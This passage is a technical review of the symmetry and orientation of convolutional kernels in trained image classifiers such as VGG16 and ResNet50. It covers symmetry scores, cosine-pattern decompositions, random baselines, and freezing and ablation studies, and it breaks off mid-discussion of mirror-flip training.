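If the last two kernels are divided by √2, a layer containing only those two has exactly the same energy profile as a layer containing only the two line detectors. When the line detectors respond to a pattern with strengths a and b, the other two respond with (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2, and the squared responses in each pair add up to a² + b². Yet the line detectors have an orientation index, as described earlier, of 1, the maximum, while the other two have an index of 0 because they respond as strongly to horizontal stripes as to vertical ones.

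The same freedom exists in any whitening layer. *Temporal Adaptation Enhances Efficient Contrast Gain Control on Natural Images* notes that whitened data stay white under any orthogonal transformation, the general form of the mixing above, and uses this freedom to choose filter shapes by other criteria. In *Natural Image Coding in V1*, a random transformation that removed pairwise correlations gave filters that favoured a band of frequencies but had no regular shape, while independent component analysis (ICA), which also tries to remove more complicated dependencies between outputs, gave oriented filters.

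As a partial exception, the profile does imply orientation when nearly all of a small kernel's energy lies in its two gradient components, because the kernel then has to be a ramp at some angle. But this would also be true of kernels trained on phase-scrambled images, and it doesn't account for bars or the long, narrow stripes in AlexNet.

The linear theory also cannot explain why a trained layer has different filters for different angles. In its derivation, the gradient is the same for every filter, so training adds the same pattern to all of them.

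Sparse coding can, in principle, explain the orientation. Olshausen and Field approximately whitened their photographs before training, apart from the finest detail, so the orientation came from the demand for sparseness. A classifier with ReLU is also nonlinear and can respond to the statistics that define an edge. The same property of photographs could plausibly produce oriented filters in both cases, but the energy profiles do not establish this. They show that the filters in the networks with random labels covered the same frequencies, but not whether those filters were oriented.

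### Freezing the first layer

Deep networks learn oriented filters in their first layer but evidently don't need them for recognition. Chowers and Weiss trained VGG networks of different depths on CIFAR-10 with the first layer frozen at its random starting weights. This lowered training and validation accuracy somewhat in shallower networks, but the difference shrank with depth until it was almost invisible.

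Gavrikov and Keuper (2023), in *The Power of Linear Combinations*, went further and froze every kernel larger than 1×1, at all depths. The loss of accuracy depended on the architecture. On CIFAR-10, networks that place 1×1 convolutions after the larger ones, such as ResNet50, lost less than two percentage points, while networks without that arrangement lost at least 16. On ImageNet, networks with the arrangement lost between 3 and 8 points, and ResNet-18 lost 35.

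A 1×1 convolution computes weighted sums of the channels it receives. If no other step comes between it and the preceding convolution, a weighted sum of the outputs of several kernels equals the output of a single kernel, which is the weighted sum of those kernels. Nine random 3×3 kernels applied to one channel are almost certainly enough to build any 3×3 kernel, including an edge detector. In practice, ReLU and other steps usually come between the two convolutions, which makes the reconstruction less exact.

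To test this explanation, Gavrikov and Keuper used ResNet-18d, a variant of ResNet-18, with every kernel larger than 1×1 frozen at random values. This network reached 37.85% accuracy on ImageNet. They also tested a version with 1×1 convolutions added directly after the frozen kernels, with no ReLU between them. With 64 times as many random filters to combine, this version reached 72.46%, compared with 72.60% for the ordinary trained network.

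A network with random first-layer weights may still construct oriented filters by combining the outputs of that layer, so good accuracy in the freezing experiments does not prove that the network can work without orientation. In Gavrikov and Keuper's networks, the combined first-layer filters came to resemble ordinary trained ones, though they were less sharp. The network does not need to train the individual kernels, provided it can train the combinations.

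Freezing reduced performance more when the kernels were larger, partly because large trained kernels concentrate their variation near the centre, while random ones spread it evenly. Chowers and Weiss's finding that freezing VGG's 3×3 filters barely reduces performance may therefore not apply to AlexNet's 11×11 filters.

### Removing oriented units

Removing oriented filters from a trained network is another way to test whether they matter. Ukita (2020), in *Causal importance of low-level feature selectivity for generalization in image recognition*, measured the orientation selectivity of individual units in several image classifiers and then disabled selected units. Removing orientation-selective units from the lower layers substantially reduced accuracy on new images, partly because responses in higher layers became less stable when the image shifted. *Selectivity considered harmful* (Leavitt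 and Morcos, 2020) summarises an earlier version of the study, reporting that removing highly selective units did more harm than removing units with low selectivity.

Ukita also found that units in the lower layers became more orientation-selective during training as accuracy on new images improved, and that networks that generalised better had more selective lower layers. These correlations fit the idea that orientation selectivity is useful, but they are weaker evidence than the removal experiments. Longer training could increase both selectivity and accuracy without one causing the other.

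This is consistent with the freezing results because the two experiments measure different things. Freezing the first layer before training tests whether the network needs to learn that layer at all, since every later layer can adapt to the frozen filters. Removing a unit after training tests how much the finished network relies on that unit. The removal deletes one term from every sum in the next layer, while the biases and the remaining kernels keep the values they learned with that term present. A network can therefore rely heavily on edge detectors even if it could have learned to use something else instead.

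Leavitt and Morcos make this criticism of removal experiments in general. They add that such experiments can underestimate the importance of a property, because if several units do the same job, removing any one has little effect. A network's reliance on particular units can also depend on how it was trained. *Potential role of developmental experience in the emergence of the parvo-magno distinction* compares a standard ImageNet network with one whose training was meant to mimic visual development. In the second network, the harm done by removing first-layer units depended more strongly on whether they were tuned to coarse or fine patterns.

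The lower layers in Ukita's study may also include more than the first layer, whereas the VGG experiment froze only the first, so the second could still learn oriented filters. Both results would make sense if a network needs oriented filters somewhere near the input but not in any particular layer.

Leavitt and Morcos used a method that could test this more directly, though they applied it to selectivity for object categories rather than orientation. They added a penalty to the training objective that discouraged this selectivity throughout the network, so the network had to learn without it from the start. In a ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10, the penalty reduced selectivity almost to zero, while accuracy fell by about 2%. A similar penalty on orientation selectivity, applied to all the early layers, would prevent a network from rebuilding its edge detectors one layer later.

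## How the symmetry of a kernel is measured

The claim that kernels change with depth rests on symmetry scores, which are computed from the weights without test images. The score for single kernels and the score for a layer's mean kernel both depend on which rotations and reflections must leave a kernel unchanged for it to count as symmetric.

### Point symmetry and square symmetry

Put the origin at the centre of the kernel, so that K(x, y) is the weight x columns to the right of the centre and y rows below it. A kernel has point symmetry if a half turn leaves it unchanged:

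K(x, y) = K(−x, −y)

It has square symmetry if it also survives every other way of fitting a square back onto itself. There are eight in all: leaving it alone, rotating it by 90°, 180° or 270°, and reflecting it across the vertical axis, the horizontal axis or either diagonal. Mathematicians call this set D4. In symbols,

K(x, y) = K(±x, ±y) = K(±y, ±x)

for every choice of signs. For a 3×3 kernel the definitions allow these patterns:

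```
no symmetry    point symmetry    square symmetry
 a  b  c          a  b  c            a  b  a
 d  e  f          d  e  d            b  e  b
 g  h  i          c  b  a            a  b  a
```

Point symmetry leaves five of the nine weights in a 3×3 kernel free, and square symmetry leaves three. In a 5×5 kernel, they leave 13 and 6 of the 25 weights free. In *SymNet*, Dzhezyan and Cecotti (2019) built networks whose kernels must have one of these symmetries. They also tried a constraint under which a half turn reverses the sign of every weight. Kernels that satisfy it are odd, in the sense introduced with the Gabor function. The Sobel operator satisfies only this one of the three constraints.

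### Splitting a kernel into two parts

Few trained kernels are exactly symmetric, so a useful score has to measure degrees of symmetry. Frija-Altarac and Toews split each kernel into a symmetric part, which is the average of its eight rotated and reflected versions, and an antisymmetric part, which is whatever remains:

K_s = (1/8) Σ_T T(K)
K_a = K − K_s

Here T runs over the eight symmetries of the square. K_s always has square symmetry, because rotating or reflecting it only reorders the eight versions in the average.

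In a 3×3 kernel the calculation is short. The average replaces each corner weight with the mean of the four corners, and each weight in the middle of a side with the mean of those four. The centre stays as it is. Frija-Altarac gives this example:

```
     K                K_s                  K_a
-2   2  -1     -1.0  1.5 -1.0     -1.0  0.5  0.0
 1  -1   3  =   1.5 -1.0  1.5  +  -0.5  0.0  1.5
-1   0   0     -1.0  1.5 -1.0      0.0 -1.5  1.0
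```

The corners −2, −1, −1 and 0 average −1, and the sides 2, 1, 3 and 0 average 1.5.

The two parts are orthogonal, which means that multiplying them weight by weight and adding up the products gives zero. Within each group of weights K_s is constant, while K_a sums to zero because the group's mean has gone. The corners therefore contribute −1 × (−1 + 0 + 0 + 1) = 0, the sides 1.5 × (0.5 − 0.5 + 1.5 − 1.5) = 0, and the centre −1 × 0 = 0. If the energy of a kernel, ‖K‖², is the sum of its squared weights, then

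‖K‖² = ‖K_s‖² + 2 Σ K_s K_a + ‖K_a‖² = ‖K_s‖² + ‖K_a‖²

since the middle term vanishes. In the example, 21 = 14 + 7. The antisymmetric share is

β² = ‖K_a‖² / ‖K‖²

which here is 7/21, or 1/3. It is 0 for a kernel with square symmetry and 1 for a kernel whose eight versions cancel out completely. Multiplying all the weights by the same number, including a negative one, makes no difference to it.

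Shukla and Toews (2026), in *A Unified Framework for the Mechanics of Information in Convolutional Neural Network*, group weights by their distance from the centre. In odd-sized kernels up to 9×9, this gives the same groups as matching positions by rotations and reflections of the square. The two groupings differ slightly in AlexNet's 11×11 filters, where the positions (5, 0) and (3, 4) are both five pixels from the centre but no rotation or reflection of the square takes one to the other.

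### What the antisymmetric share picks up

Some familiar kernels show how β² relates to the orientation index described earlier, which is 1 for a kernel that ignores stripes at right angles to its preferred ones and 0 for a kernel that responds to both equally:

| Kernel | Rows | β² | Orientation index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | (1, 2, 1), (2, 4, 2), (1, 2, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| Vertical-line detector | (−1, 2, −1) three times | 0.5 | 1 |
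| One-pixel shift | (0, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1), (0, 0, 0) | 0.75 | 0 |
| Sobel operator | (−1, 0, 1), (−2, 0, 2), (−1, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 |

The Sobel operator's corners average zero and so do its sides, so it has no symmetric part at all. The Gaussian has nothing else. Between them is the line detector. Its corners average −1, its sides average 0.5 and its centre is 2, which splits its energy of 18 into two equal halves:

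```
    K_s                  K_a
-1.0  0.5 -1.0      0.0  1.5  0.0
 0.5  2.0  0.5     -1.5  0.0 -1.5
-1.0  0.5 -1.0      0.0  1.5  0.0
```

The line detector has point symmetry and is as orientation-selective as the Sobel operator, but its β² is half as large. The one-pixel shift copies the image one position to the side, so it responds equally to stripes at every angle, even though three-quarters of its energy is antisymmetric. Orientation selectivity and antisymmetry are therefore different properties, and a histogram of β² does not show how many kernels are edge detectors.

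If a kernel has β² = 0, its orientation index must be 0, because a quarter turn leaves the kernel unchanged and it therefore responds equally to vertical and horizontal stripes. Its response to diagonal stripes can still differ. For example, the kernel with rows (1, −2, 1), (−2, 4, −2), (1, −2, 1) has square symmetry and gives exactly zero for any vertical or horizontal stripes, but it responds to diagonal ones.

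The word "antisymmetric" can also mislead. In one dimension, what remains after one subtracts the symmetric part is always odd, and Frija-Altarac and Toews use "odd" for the two-dimensional remainder as well. But the remainder can contain patterns that a half turn leaves unchanged. Cohen and Welling (2016), in *Steerable CNNs*, worked out how 3×3 kernels divide up under the eight symmetries. Of the nine independent directions in which such a kernel can vary, three have square symmetry and four change sign under a half turn. The other two survive a half turn but change sign under a quarter turn:

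```
 0  1  0      1  0 -1
-1  0 -1      0  0  0
 0  1  0     -1  0  1
```

Both count as fully antisymmetric, with β² = 1. The left one is the antisymmetric part of the line detector, apart from its scale. Splitting kernels by the half turn alone would give the line detector a score of 0 instead of 0.5.

β² is also sensitive to the average weight. Shukla and Toews split a kernel in which the numbers from 1 to 9 spiral around the centre, with rows (7, 8, 9), (6, 1, 2), (5, 4, 3). It looks thoroughly lopsided, but the antisymmetric part has an energy of only 40 out of 285, so β² is 0.14. Subtracting 5 from every weight leaves the antisymmetric part exactly as it was and reduces the total energy to 60, which raises β² to 0.67. If β² falls from one layer to the next, the kernels may have lost their directional pattern, or they may have kept it and gained a constant. A finer breakdown can tell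 these apart.

### The nine cosine patterns

The discrete cosine transform (DCT), best known from JPEG compression, provides that breakdown. It writes a kernel as a weighted sum of fixed patterns. *Harmonic Networks with Limited Training Samples* (2019) gives the patterns for a k×k kernel as

D_{u,v}(x, y) = cos[π(x + ½)u/k] · cos[π(y + ½)v/k]

where x and y count pixels from the top left corner, starting at 0, and u and v are the horizontal and vertical frequencies, from 0 to k − 1. When k = 3, each cosine can take only three shapes: 1, 1, 1 at frequency 0; 0.87, 0, −0.87 at frequency 1; and 0.5, −1, 0.5 at frequency 2. Multiplying a horizontal shape by a vertical one, and rescaling to whole numbers, gives nine patterns:

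```
           u = 0          u = 1          u = 2

v = 0     1  1  1        1  0 -1        1 -2  1
          1  1  1        1  0 -1        1 -2  1
          1  1  1        1  0 -1        1 -2  1

v = 1     1  1  1        1  0 -1        1 -2  1
          0  0  0        0  0  0        0  0  0
         -1 -1 -1       -1  0  1       -1  2 -1

v = 2     1  1  1        1  0 -1        1 -2  1
         -2 -2 -2       -2  0  2       -2  4 -2
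          1  1  1        1  0 -1        1 -2  1
```

The constant pattern, D_{0,0}, is the sum component. The two ramps, D_{1,0} and D_{0,1}, are the gradient components, and the horizontal one is the Prewitt operator with its signs reversed. All nine patterns are orthogonal, so every 3×3 kernel has exactly one set of nine coefficients. Scaling each pattern to an energy of 1 makes the squared coefficients add up to the energy of the kernel. The kernel can be recovered exactly from its coefficients, and Chęciński and Wawrzyński (2020) train the coefficients directly in *DCT-Conv* and calculate the kernels from them.

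Frija-Altarac classifies a pattern as antisymmetric if either frequency is odd, which covers five of the nine, and as symmetric if both frequencies are even and equal, which covers D_{0,0} and D_{2,2}. The remaining two, D_{2,0} and D_{0,2}, are line detectors with their signs reversed, and each is half symmetric and half antisymmetric. Their sum is symmetric and their difference is antisymmetric.

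The DCT is one of several ways to divide a kernel into nine orthogonal patterns, and it suits photographs. According to *Harmonic Convolutional Networks based on Discrete Cosine Transform* (2020), it closely approximates principal component analysis (PCA) on natural images, and its patterns are the same for every dataset. The sum and gradient components match the coarse patterns that come first in PCA.

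Frija-Altarac and Toews approximate the symmetric part of a 3×3 kernel by the sum component alone, and the antisymmetric part by the two gradients. The approximation has some support because these three patterns hold most of the energy in the trained networks they examined, but it doesn't hold for kernels in general. In the thesis example with β² = 1/3, the symmetric part has an energy of 14, of which only 0.11 belongs to the sum component and 11.1 belongs to D_{2,2}. The gradients account for 2.7 of the 7 units of antisymmetric energy.

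A low β² alone doesn't show whether a kernel contains the sum component or D_{2,2}, because both are perfectly symmetric. The sum component averages a neighbourhood, whereas D_{2,2} gives zero wherever the input is uniform. This difference matters for the idea that symmetric kernels gather information from their surroundings.

### What random kernels score

A network's weights usually start out as random numbers averaging zero, so a trained layer's β² needs comparing with that of random kernels. A 3×3 kernel has three symmetric directions (D_{0,0}, D_{2,2} and the sum of the two line patterns) and six antisymmetric ones, so a random kernel should on average have two-thirds of its energy in the antisymmetric part.

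Frija-Altarac derives the whole distribution. Suppose the nine weights are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance σ². The coefficients along any nine orthogonal patterns of unit energy then have the same distribution as the weights, because the normal distribution looks the same from every direction. So ‖K_s‖²/σ² is a sum of three squared standard normal variables, and ‖K_a‖²/σ² is an independent sum of six. By definition these are chi-squared variables with 3 and 6 degrees of freedom, and the share of the total that comes from the antisymmetric one has a beta distribution:

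β² ~ Beta(6/2, 3/2) = Beta(3, 1.5)

The distribution has mean 3/(3 + 1.5) = 2/3, and its density at a value b is (105/16) b² √(1 − b). If the weights come from a uniform distribution centred on zero instead, the density changes but the mean is still 2/3.

The thesis calls a kernel symmetric if β² is below 0.25, antisymmetric if it is above 0.75, and mixed in between. Integrating the density shows that about 3% of random 3×3 kernels are symmetric, 57% are mixed and 40% are antisymmetric. A trained layer with equal numbers of symmetric and antisymmetric kernels would therefore be far from random. The kernel with β² = 1/3 counts as mixed, but it is more symmetric than about 93% of random ones.

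Keeping only the strongest kernels, as Frija-Altarac did, does not change this baseline. In a normally distributed kernel, the total energy is independent of how it divides between the two parts, so the strongest random kernels have the same distribution of β² as the rest.

Kernel size does change it. A k×k kernel has R = m(m + 1)/2 symmetric directions, where m is k/2 rounded up, and the baseline becomes Beta((k² − R)/2, R/2):

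| Size | Symmetric directions | Antisymmetric directions | Mean β² | Below 0.25 | Above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2×2 | 1 | 3 | 0.75 | 6% | 61% |
| 3×3 | 3 | 6 | 0.67 | 3% | 40% |
| 5×5 | 6 | 19 | 0.76 | under 0.01% | 58% |
| 7×7 | 10 | 39 | 0.80 | almost none | 74% |

Before training, larger odd-sized kernels are more antisymmetric on average, with the mean β² rising from 0.67 for 3×3 kernels towards 7/8. ResNet50 has 7×7 kernels in its first layer and 3×3 kernels further on, so its average β² would fall from 0.80 to 0.67 even without training. In AlexNet, which goes from 11×11 kernels in the first layer to 3×3 kernels in the last three convolutional layers, it would fall from 0.83 to 0.67. Kernel size would not cause such a fall in VGG16 because all its kernels are 3×3.

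### Scoring the mean kernel

Alsallakh and colleagues average a layer's kernels across both filters and input channels. If K is this mean kernel and K̂ = K/‖K‖ is the same kernel scaled to an energy of 1, the score is

S(K) = 1 − (1/14) Σ_T ‖T(K̂) − K̂‖

The sum runs over seven of the eight symmetries of the square, excluding the one that changes nothing. Each term is the distance between the kernel and its rotated or reflected version. Two kernels of unit energy can be at most 2 apart, when one is the negative of the other, so dividing the sum by 14 keeps the score between 0 and 1.

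A kernel with square symmetry scores 1. Reflecting the Sobel operator across the horizontal axis leaves it unchanged, so the distance is 0. The half turn and the reflection across the vertical axis both reverse its sign, so each has a distance of 2. The two quarter turns and two diagonal reflections produce kernels orthogonal to the original, each at a distance of √2. The total is 4 + 4√2 ≈ 9.66, so S = 1 − 9.66/14 ≈ 0.31. The line detector scores about 0.60.

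S and β² measure nearly the same property of a kernel. The squared distance between K̂ and T(K̂) is 2 minus twice the sum of their products. The sum of these squared distances over all eight symmetries is 16 − 16(1 − β²) = 16β², so the seven in the score average 16β²/7. The match isn't exact because S uses plain distances instead of squared ones, but S can never fall below 1 − 2β/√7. This limit is 0.24 for a completely antisymmetric kernel, so a bar at 0.3 on a chart of S is close to the bottom of the scale.

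The more important difference is that averaging can cancel opposite gradients, as noted earlier. Here are two strong ones with 1 added to every weight:

```
     A              B            mean
-1   1   3      3   1  -1      1   1   1
-3   1   5      5   1  -3      1   1   1
-1   1   3      3   1  -1      1   1   1
```

A and B each have a β² of 48/57, or 0.84, and an S of about 0.37. Their mean has a β² of 0 and an S of 1.

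In a large layer the cancellation can be far more extreme. Suppose that all 262,144 kernels in one of VGG16's deepest layers had the same sum component, holding 0.1% of each kernel's energy, and that the other 99.9% was antisymmetric, with gradients pointing in random directions. Averaging n independent gradients divides their energy by about n but leaves the energy of the shared component unchanged. The mean kernel would have a β² of about 0.004, so it would look almost perfectly symmetric even though the individual kernels were almost entirely antisymmetric.

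The mean of many random kernels is itself a random kernel, and its S has the same Beta(3, 1.5) distribution as the S of any one of them. A high S in a trained layer therefore reveals a symmetric component that training produced and that many kernels share. It does not show how large that component is in a typical kernel, and Alsallakh and colleagues themselves contrast the symmetry of the mean kernels with individual neurons, which can favour particular directions.

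A low S shows that at least some of the kernels are asymmetric, because kernels with perfect square symmetry always have a symmetric mean. Their asymmetry may be slight, though. If half the kernels in a layer have large positive sum components and the other half have equally large negative ones, those components cancel, and a faint tilt that all the kernels share can dominate the mean.

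## How symmetry changes with depth in trained classifiers

Both layer-by-layer measurements of kernel symmetry show more symmetry in the deeper layers. Frija-Altarac counted individual kernels, while Alsallakh and colleagues scored mean kernels. Neither result follows from the other, so their agreement adds some support for the trend, but both methods have weaknesses that affect the early layers most.

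### Counting individual kernels

Frija-Altarac's chart of β², the antisymmetric share, has a bar for each of VGG16's 13 convolutional layers and each of ResNet50's 16 layers with 3×3 kernels. Each bar shows the proportions of kernels that are symmetric (β² up to 0.25), antisymmetric (0.75 or more) and mixed (in between).

In both networks, the early layers are mainly antisymmetric and the deeper layers mainly symmetric. Most random kernels are mixed, but training generally pushes a layer's kernels noticeably towards one of the two pure types.

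Symmetry changes differently from layer to layer in the two networks. Frija-Altarac suggests that architectural differences, such as ResNet50's shortcuts, are responsible, but leaves this for future work. The thesis describes the overall trend without giving percentages for individual layers or discussing any that go against it. It is therefore better evidence for a contrast between early and late layers than for a steady rise from each layer to the next.

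The chart omits ResNet50's first layer because its kernels are 7×7. The network's first bar is for the third convolution an image passes through, so the count cannot show whether ResNet50 starts with antisymmetric kernels. The evidence that it does comes from the pictures and gradient plots of its first-layer filters.

### One kernel in a hundred

The count covers only the strongest tenth of the channels in the strongest tenth of the filters. That is about 1% of the kernels, which comes to very different numbers in different layers of VGG16:

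| Layer | Kernels in the layer | Kernels counted (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 192 | 6 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 40 |
| 5 | 32,768 | 330 |
| 9 to 13 (each) | 262,144 | 2,600 |

A tenth of three colour channels is less than one, so the percentage for the first layer rests on the assumption that one kernel was selected from each of six filters. Six kernels are too few for a reliable percentage, because a random draw of six would include four or more antisymmetric ones about 18% of the time. The bars for the last five layers don't have this small-sample problem.

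Frija-Altarac's reason for the cut is that most trained filters contribute little to a network's performance, and that a filter's size is a reasonable guide to its importance. In *CNN Filter DB*, a survey of 1.46 billion 3×3 kernels from 647 trained networks, Gavrikov and Keuper (2022) found that on average 12% of the kernels in a layer had only near-zero weights. Those kernels certainly contribute very little, but a 99% cut removes far more than those.

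Ranking kernels by size can also bias the result in a trained layer, where β² may depend on size, though it makes no difference when the kernels are random. The Prewitt operator has an energy of 6 and a β² of 1. Adding 1 to every weight raises the energy to 15 and lowers β² to 0.4. Both kernels have the same gradient, but the more symmetric one is more likely to be selected. The strongest 1% of kernels will be more symmetric than the layer as a whole if the layer's kernels have similar gradients but very different sum components, and less symmetric if the gradients vary more than the sum components.

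In the thesis, Frija-Altarac also calculated, without this cut, how the energy of the kernels in each layer divides among the nine cosine patterns. Averaged over all layers, the sum component and the two gradient components together hold 79% of the energy in VGG16 and 62% in ResNet50, compared with 33% in random kernels.

According to the thesis, these energy distributions are similar throughout both networks. Taken literally, that doesn't fit well with a large shift from gradients to the sum component, but it may mean only that the same three patterns dominate everywhere. Frija-Altarac and Toews's paper based on the thesis includes the energy distributions for each layer but not the histograms of β².

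### Comparison with random kernels

About 40% of random 3×3 kernels count as antisymmetric and only 3% as symmetric, so an untrained layer already looks more like the trained network's early layers than its deep ones. An early layer with only antisymmetric kernels would have just 2.5 times as many of them as expected by chance, whereas a deep layer with half its kernels symmetric would have about 16 times as many symmetric kernels as expected.

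These factors are only a rough guide, because ratios exaggerate departures from a small baseline. Still, the deep layers may have moved further from their random starting point than the early ones, as measured by β², so it would be a mistake to picture the network as starting with structured kernels and gradually losing that structure.

The early layers have also changed in ways that β² does not measure, such as the alignment of the red, green and blue gradients in strongly oriented first-layer filters. β² does not depend on the directions of these gradients.

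### The mean kernel

Alsallakh and colleagues included every kernel in their averages. In VGG16 and Inception-V3 trained on ImageNet, the first layer had a lower symmetry score S than the rest, and the scores tended to rise with depth.

The rise in symmetry with depth was clearest in networks based on VGG. Alsallakh and colleagues also show that the mean kernels were highly symmetric in every layer except the first in two such networks trained on other data, one on CIFAR-100 and one on AudioSet, a collection of labelled sound clips. Symmetry changed less regularly in the ResNet family, dropping sharply mainly at layers with a stride of 2.

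For comparison, they scored a VGG16 with random weights and concluded that training produces the symmetry. The mean kernels of an untrained network would score about 0.4 on average.

Comparing layers is harder, because the mean kernels are averages of very different numbers of kernels. Take the earlier example of kernels with 0.1% of their energy in a shared sum component and the rest in randomly directed gradients, and suppose that every layer of VGG16 consisted of such kernels. The mean of n of them would have

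β² ≈ (0.999/n) / (0.001 + 0.999/n)

which gives these values:

| Layer | Kernels averaged (n) | β² of the mean kernel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 192 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 32,768 | 0.03 |
| 9 to 13 (each) | 262,144 | 0.004 |

In this example, the individual kernels are no more symmetric in the last layer than in the first, but the mean kernel goes from mostly antisymmetric to almost perfectly symmetric simply because the layers get wider. Its symmetry is lowest in the first layer and then rises, which resembles the measured profile.

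Width could therefore explain some of the rise in VGG16. It cannot explain any differences among the last five layers, which are all the same size, or the sharp drops in ResNet-18, where the layers also get wider with depth. A fairer comparison would average the same number of randomly chosen kernels from every layer.

### Why neither result implies the other

Averaging kernels can leave an antisymmetric mean if their sum components cancel, just as it can leave a symmetric mean if their gradients cancel. For example, a kernel whose three rows are all (9, 10, 11) and one whose rows are all (−11, −10, −9) are each almost perfectly symmetric, with a β² of 0.007. Their mean is the Prewitt operator, which has rows of (−1, 0, 1) and a β² of 1.

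Both kinds of cancellation seem to occur in real networks. Frija-Altarac examined the ten strongest filters in each layer of VGG16 and ResNet50 and found that the sum components within a filter usually average out to about zero. The gradients within a filter tend to lie along one line but point in opposite directions, so they partly cancel too. The mean kernel is what remains after this cancellation, so it need not resemble a typical kernel.

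The mean kernel in Gavrikov and Keuper's survey is an extreme case. They rescaled each kernel before analysis so that its largest weight in magnitude was 1 or −1. The mean of the rescaled kernels has nine nearly equal weights, between −0.036 and −0.045, so it is almost perfectly symmetric, with a β² of about 0.0003. But its energy is only 0.016, while every nonzero rescaled kernel has an energy of at least 1. The mean's symmetry is therefore very weak evidence that the individual kernels are symmetric.

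The count suggests that many strong kernels in the deep layers have large symmetric parts. The mean-kernel scores suggest that the kernels in those layers also share a symmetric component, which may be very small. Either could be true without the other, so the count and the scores are separate pieces of evidence.

The two studies took their trained networks from different software libraries, so their agreement on VGG16 probably does not come from a quirk of one set of weights. However, they examined similar designs, trained mostly on the same photographs.

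### Surveys of kernel shape

*CNN Filter DB* covers 647 networks, far more than either study. Of these, 355 are ImageNet classifiers, and the rest include networks for other tasks, such as generating images or detecting objects. Gavrikov and Keuper compared the shapes of kernels at different depths but did not measure symmetry.

Gavrikov and Keuper applied PCA to the rescaled kernels, divided each network into tenths by depth, and compared how the kernels in each tenth were distributed along the components. The further apart two tenths were, the more their kernels differed. The last tenth was the most distinctive, followed by the second-to-last and the first. Still, they describe the differences between depths as rather small overall.

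A wholesale change from antisymmetric to symmetric kernels would move energy from the gradients into the sum component, so it should show up in this comparison. The small differences suggest that the change is milder across all kernels and many designs than among the strongest kernels of VGG16 and ResNet50. This evidence is only indirect, because rescaling gives a weak kernel as much influence as a strong one. The trend could be real among the strong kernels that Frija-Altarac counted but faint in the rest.

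Gavrikov and Keuper also measured how varied the kernels in each layer are. If p_i is the share of the variation that lies along principal component i, the entropy is

H = −Σ_i p_i log₁₀ p_i

The entropy is 0 if all the variation lies along one component and about 0.95 if it is spread equally over all nine. The average entropy fell from 0.75 in the early layers to 0.5 in the late ones. A value of 0.75 corresponds to equal variation along between five and six components (10^0.75 ≈ 5.6), and 0.5 corresponds to about three (10^0.5 ≈ 3.2).

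Entropy falls with depth, so deep kernels are less varied. This fits the trend in symmetry but does not confirm it, because entropy would fall whether most of the kernels in a layer became blurs of different strengths or vertical gradients. The decline was faster in networks much larger than their task required, so it may partly reflect spare capacity. Networks trained to withstand deliberately altered images kept a higher entropy throughout.

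The survey also gives some idea of how far to trust results from a single trained copy of a network. When Gavrikov and Keuper retrained small networks on CIFAR-10 from different random starts, most developed very similar distributions of kernel shapes. Networks from the same family trained for the same task also differed very little. Repeating the β² count on another VGG network would therefore probably give a similar result, and testing a different design would be more informative. Classifiers differed most in their earliest and deepest layers, which are the layers compared in the claim about depth.

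Fukuzaki and Ikehara (2022) conducted a smaller survey, covering only VGG16. Frija-Altarac reports that they applied PCA to its kernels across layers and found the energy concentrated in a few components that closely resemble the sum and gradient patterns. This supports describing small kernels in terms of those three patterns, but it does not establish that the sum component grows relative to the gradients with depth.

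Later work from the same group, by Shukla and Toews (the thesis supervisor), focuses instead on extending the thesis's theory of how kernels move information and demonstrating it on 3D images, from brain scans to galaxies. The evidence that individual kernels become more symmetric with depth still seems to rest on the strongest 1% of kernels in VGG16 and ResNet50.

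## What makes kernels symmetric or keeps them from being so

Most of the evidence about what causes kernel symmetry concerns the mean kernel of each layer, and several of the causes below seem to work mainly by making the asymmetries of individual kernels cancel in that mean. The best-understood cause is image size, which happens to make some layers of ResNets less symmetric than they would otherwise be.

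### Data and task

An untrained VGG16 lacks this symmetry, and how much it gains in training depends on the data and the task. Alsallakh and colleagues found consistently high symmetry in classifiers trained on ImageNet, CIFAR and Places365, a dataset of scene photographs. A VGG16 trained to read the digits in photographs of house numbers also had high symmetry, except in a few layers. One trained to count the heads in an image had much less.

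They suggest that symmetry emerges when turning a picture does not change the right answer, which is true for a picture of a dog but not always for a letter. But their own results fit this badly. The digit network was highly symmetric, even though a half turn makes a 6 into a 9. The head-counting network was not, even though turning a picture does not change the number of heads in it. The suggestion also fits badly with the network trained on sound clips, because such networks usually receive sound as a spectrogram, with time along one axis and pitch along the other, and a quarter turn would swap the two.

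The head-counting result comes from a single published network, so the low symmetry of its kernels may be due more to how that network was trained than to the counting task.

Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert (2023), in *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?*, tested the effect of rotated data more directly. They trained three small seven-layer networks on handwritten digits, leaving out 0, 1, 6 and 8 because rotation makes them ambiguous or barely changes how they look. They trained the first network to identify upright digits, the second to identify digits rotated by random multiples of 90°, and the third to identify both the digit and its rotation. The symmetry of the networks' internal features hardly differed until the late layers. If training with labels that don't change under rotation made features symmetric, the second network's features should have been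 more symmetric than the others'.

In the early and middle layers of all three, rotating the image tended to move a feature's response to a different channel. The networks had learned rotated copies of the same detector more than symmetric detectors. Bruintjes and colleagues measured activation maps, not kernels, but rotated copies would affect the mean kernel, because the average of any kernel's four rotated versions stays the same after a quarter turn.

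Maass Martínez and Fontbona (2024), in *Symmetries in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, analysed very wide, shallow networks trained on data with a symmetry, meaning that each example is as likely as its transformed version. In the limit of infinite width, training preserves the symmetry if the distribution of starting weights has it too. Individual units can be asymmetric, as long as each kind of unit is as common as its transformed versions. Photographs nearly meet the condition on the data for mirror images, but not for rotations, because the sky is usually at the top.

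### Mirror images in training

People who train image classifiers commonly flip training pictures left to right at random, so that the network trains on both versions. Alsallakh and colleagues noticed that this makes the mean kernels more symmetric, though they give no figures.

Bökman and Kahl (2023), in *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries*, argue that a network trained with random left-right flips and its mirror image are equally typical results of that training. Suppose a network starts with random weights, and a copy starts with every kernel mirrored left to right. If the original is trained on a sequence of pictures and the copy on their mirror images, the copy stays a mirror image of the original throughout, at least if strides and pooling treat left and right alike. Random flips make the two sequences equally likely.

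The next step relies on a conjecture that one can usually bring two such networks close together by reordering their channels. If that holds here, mirroring all the kernels of the original network gives roughly the same kernels in a different order:

flip(K_{n,c}) ≈ K_{n′,c′}

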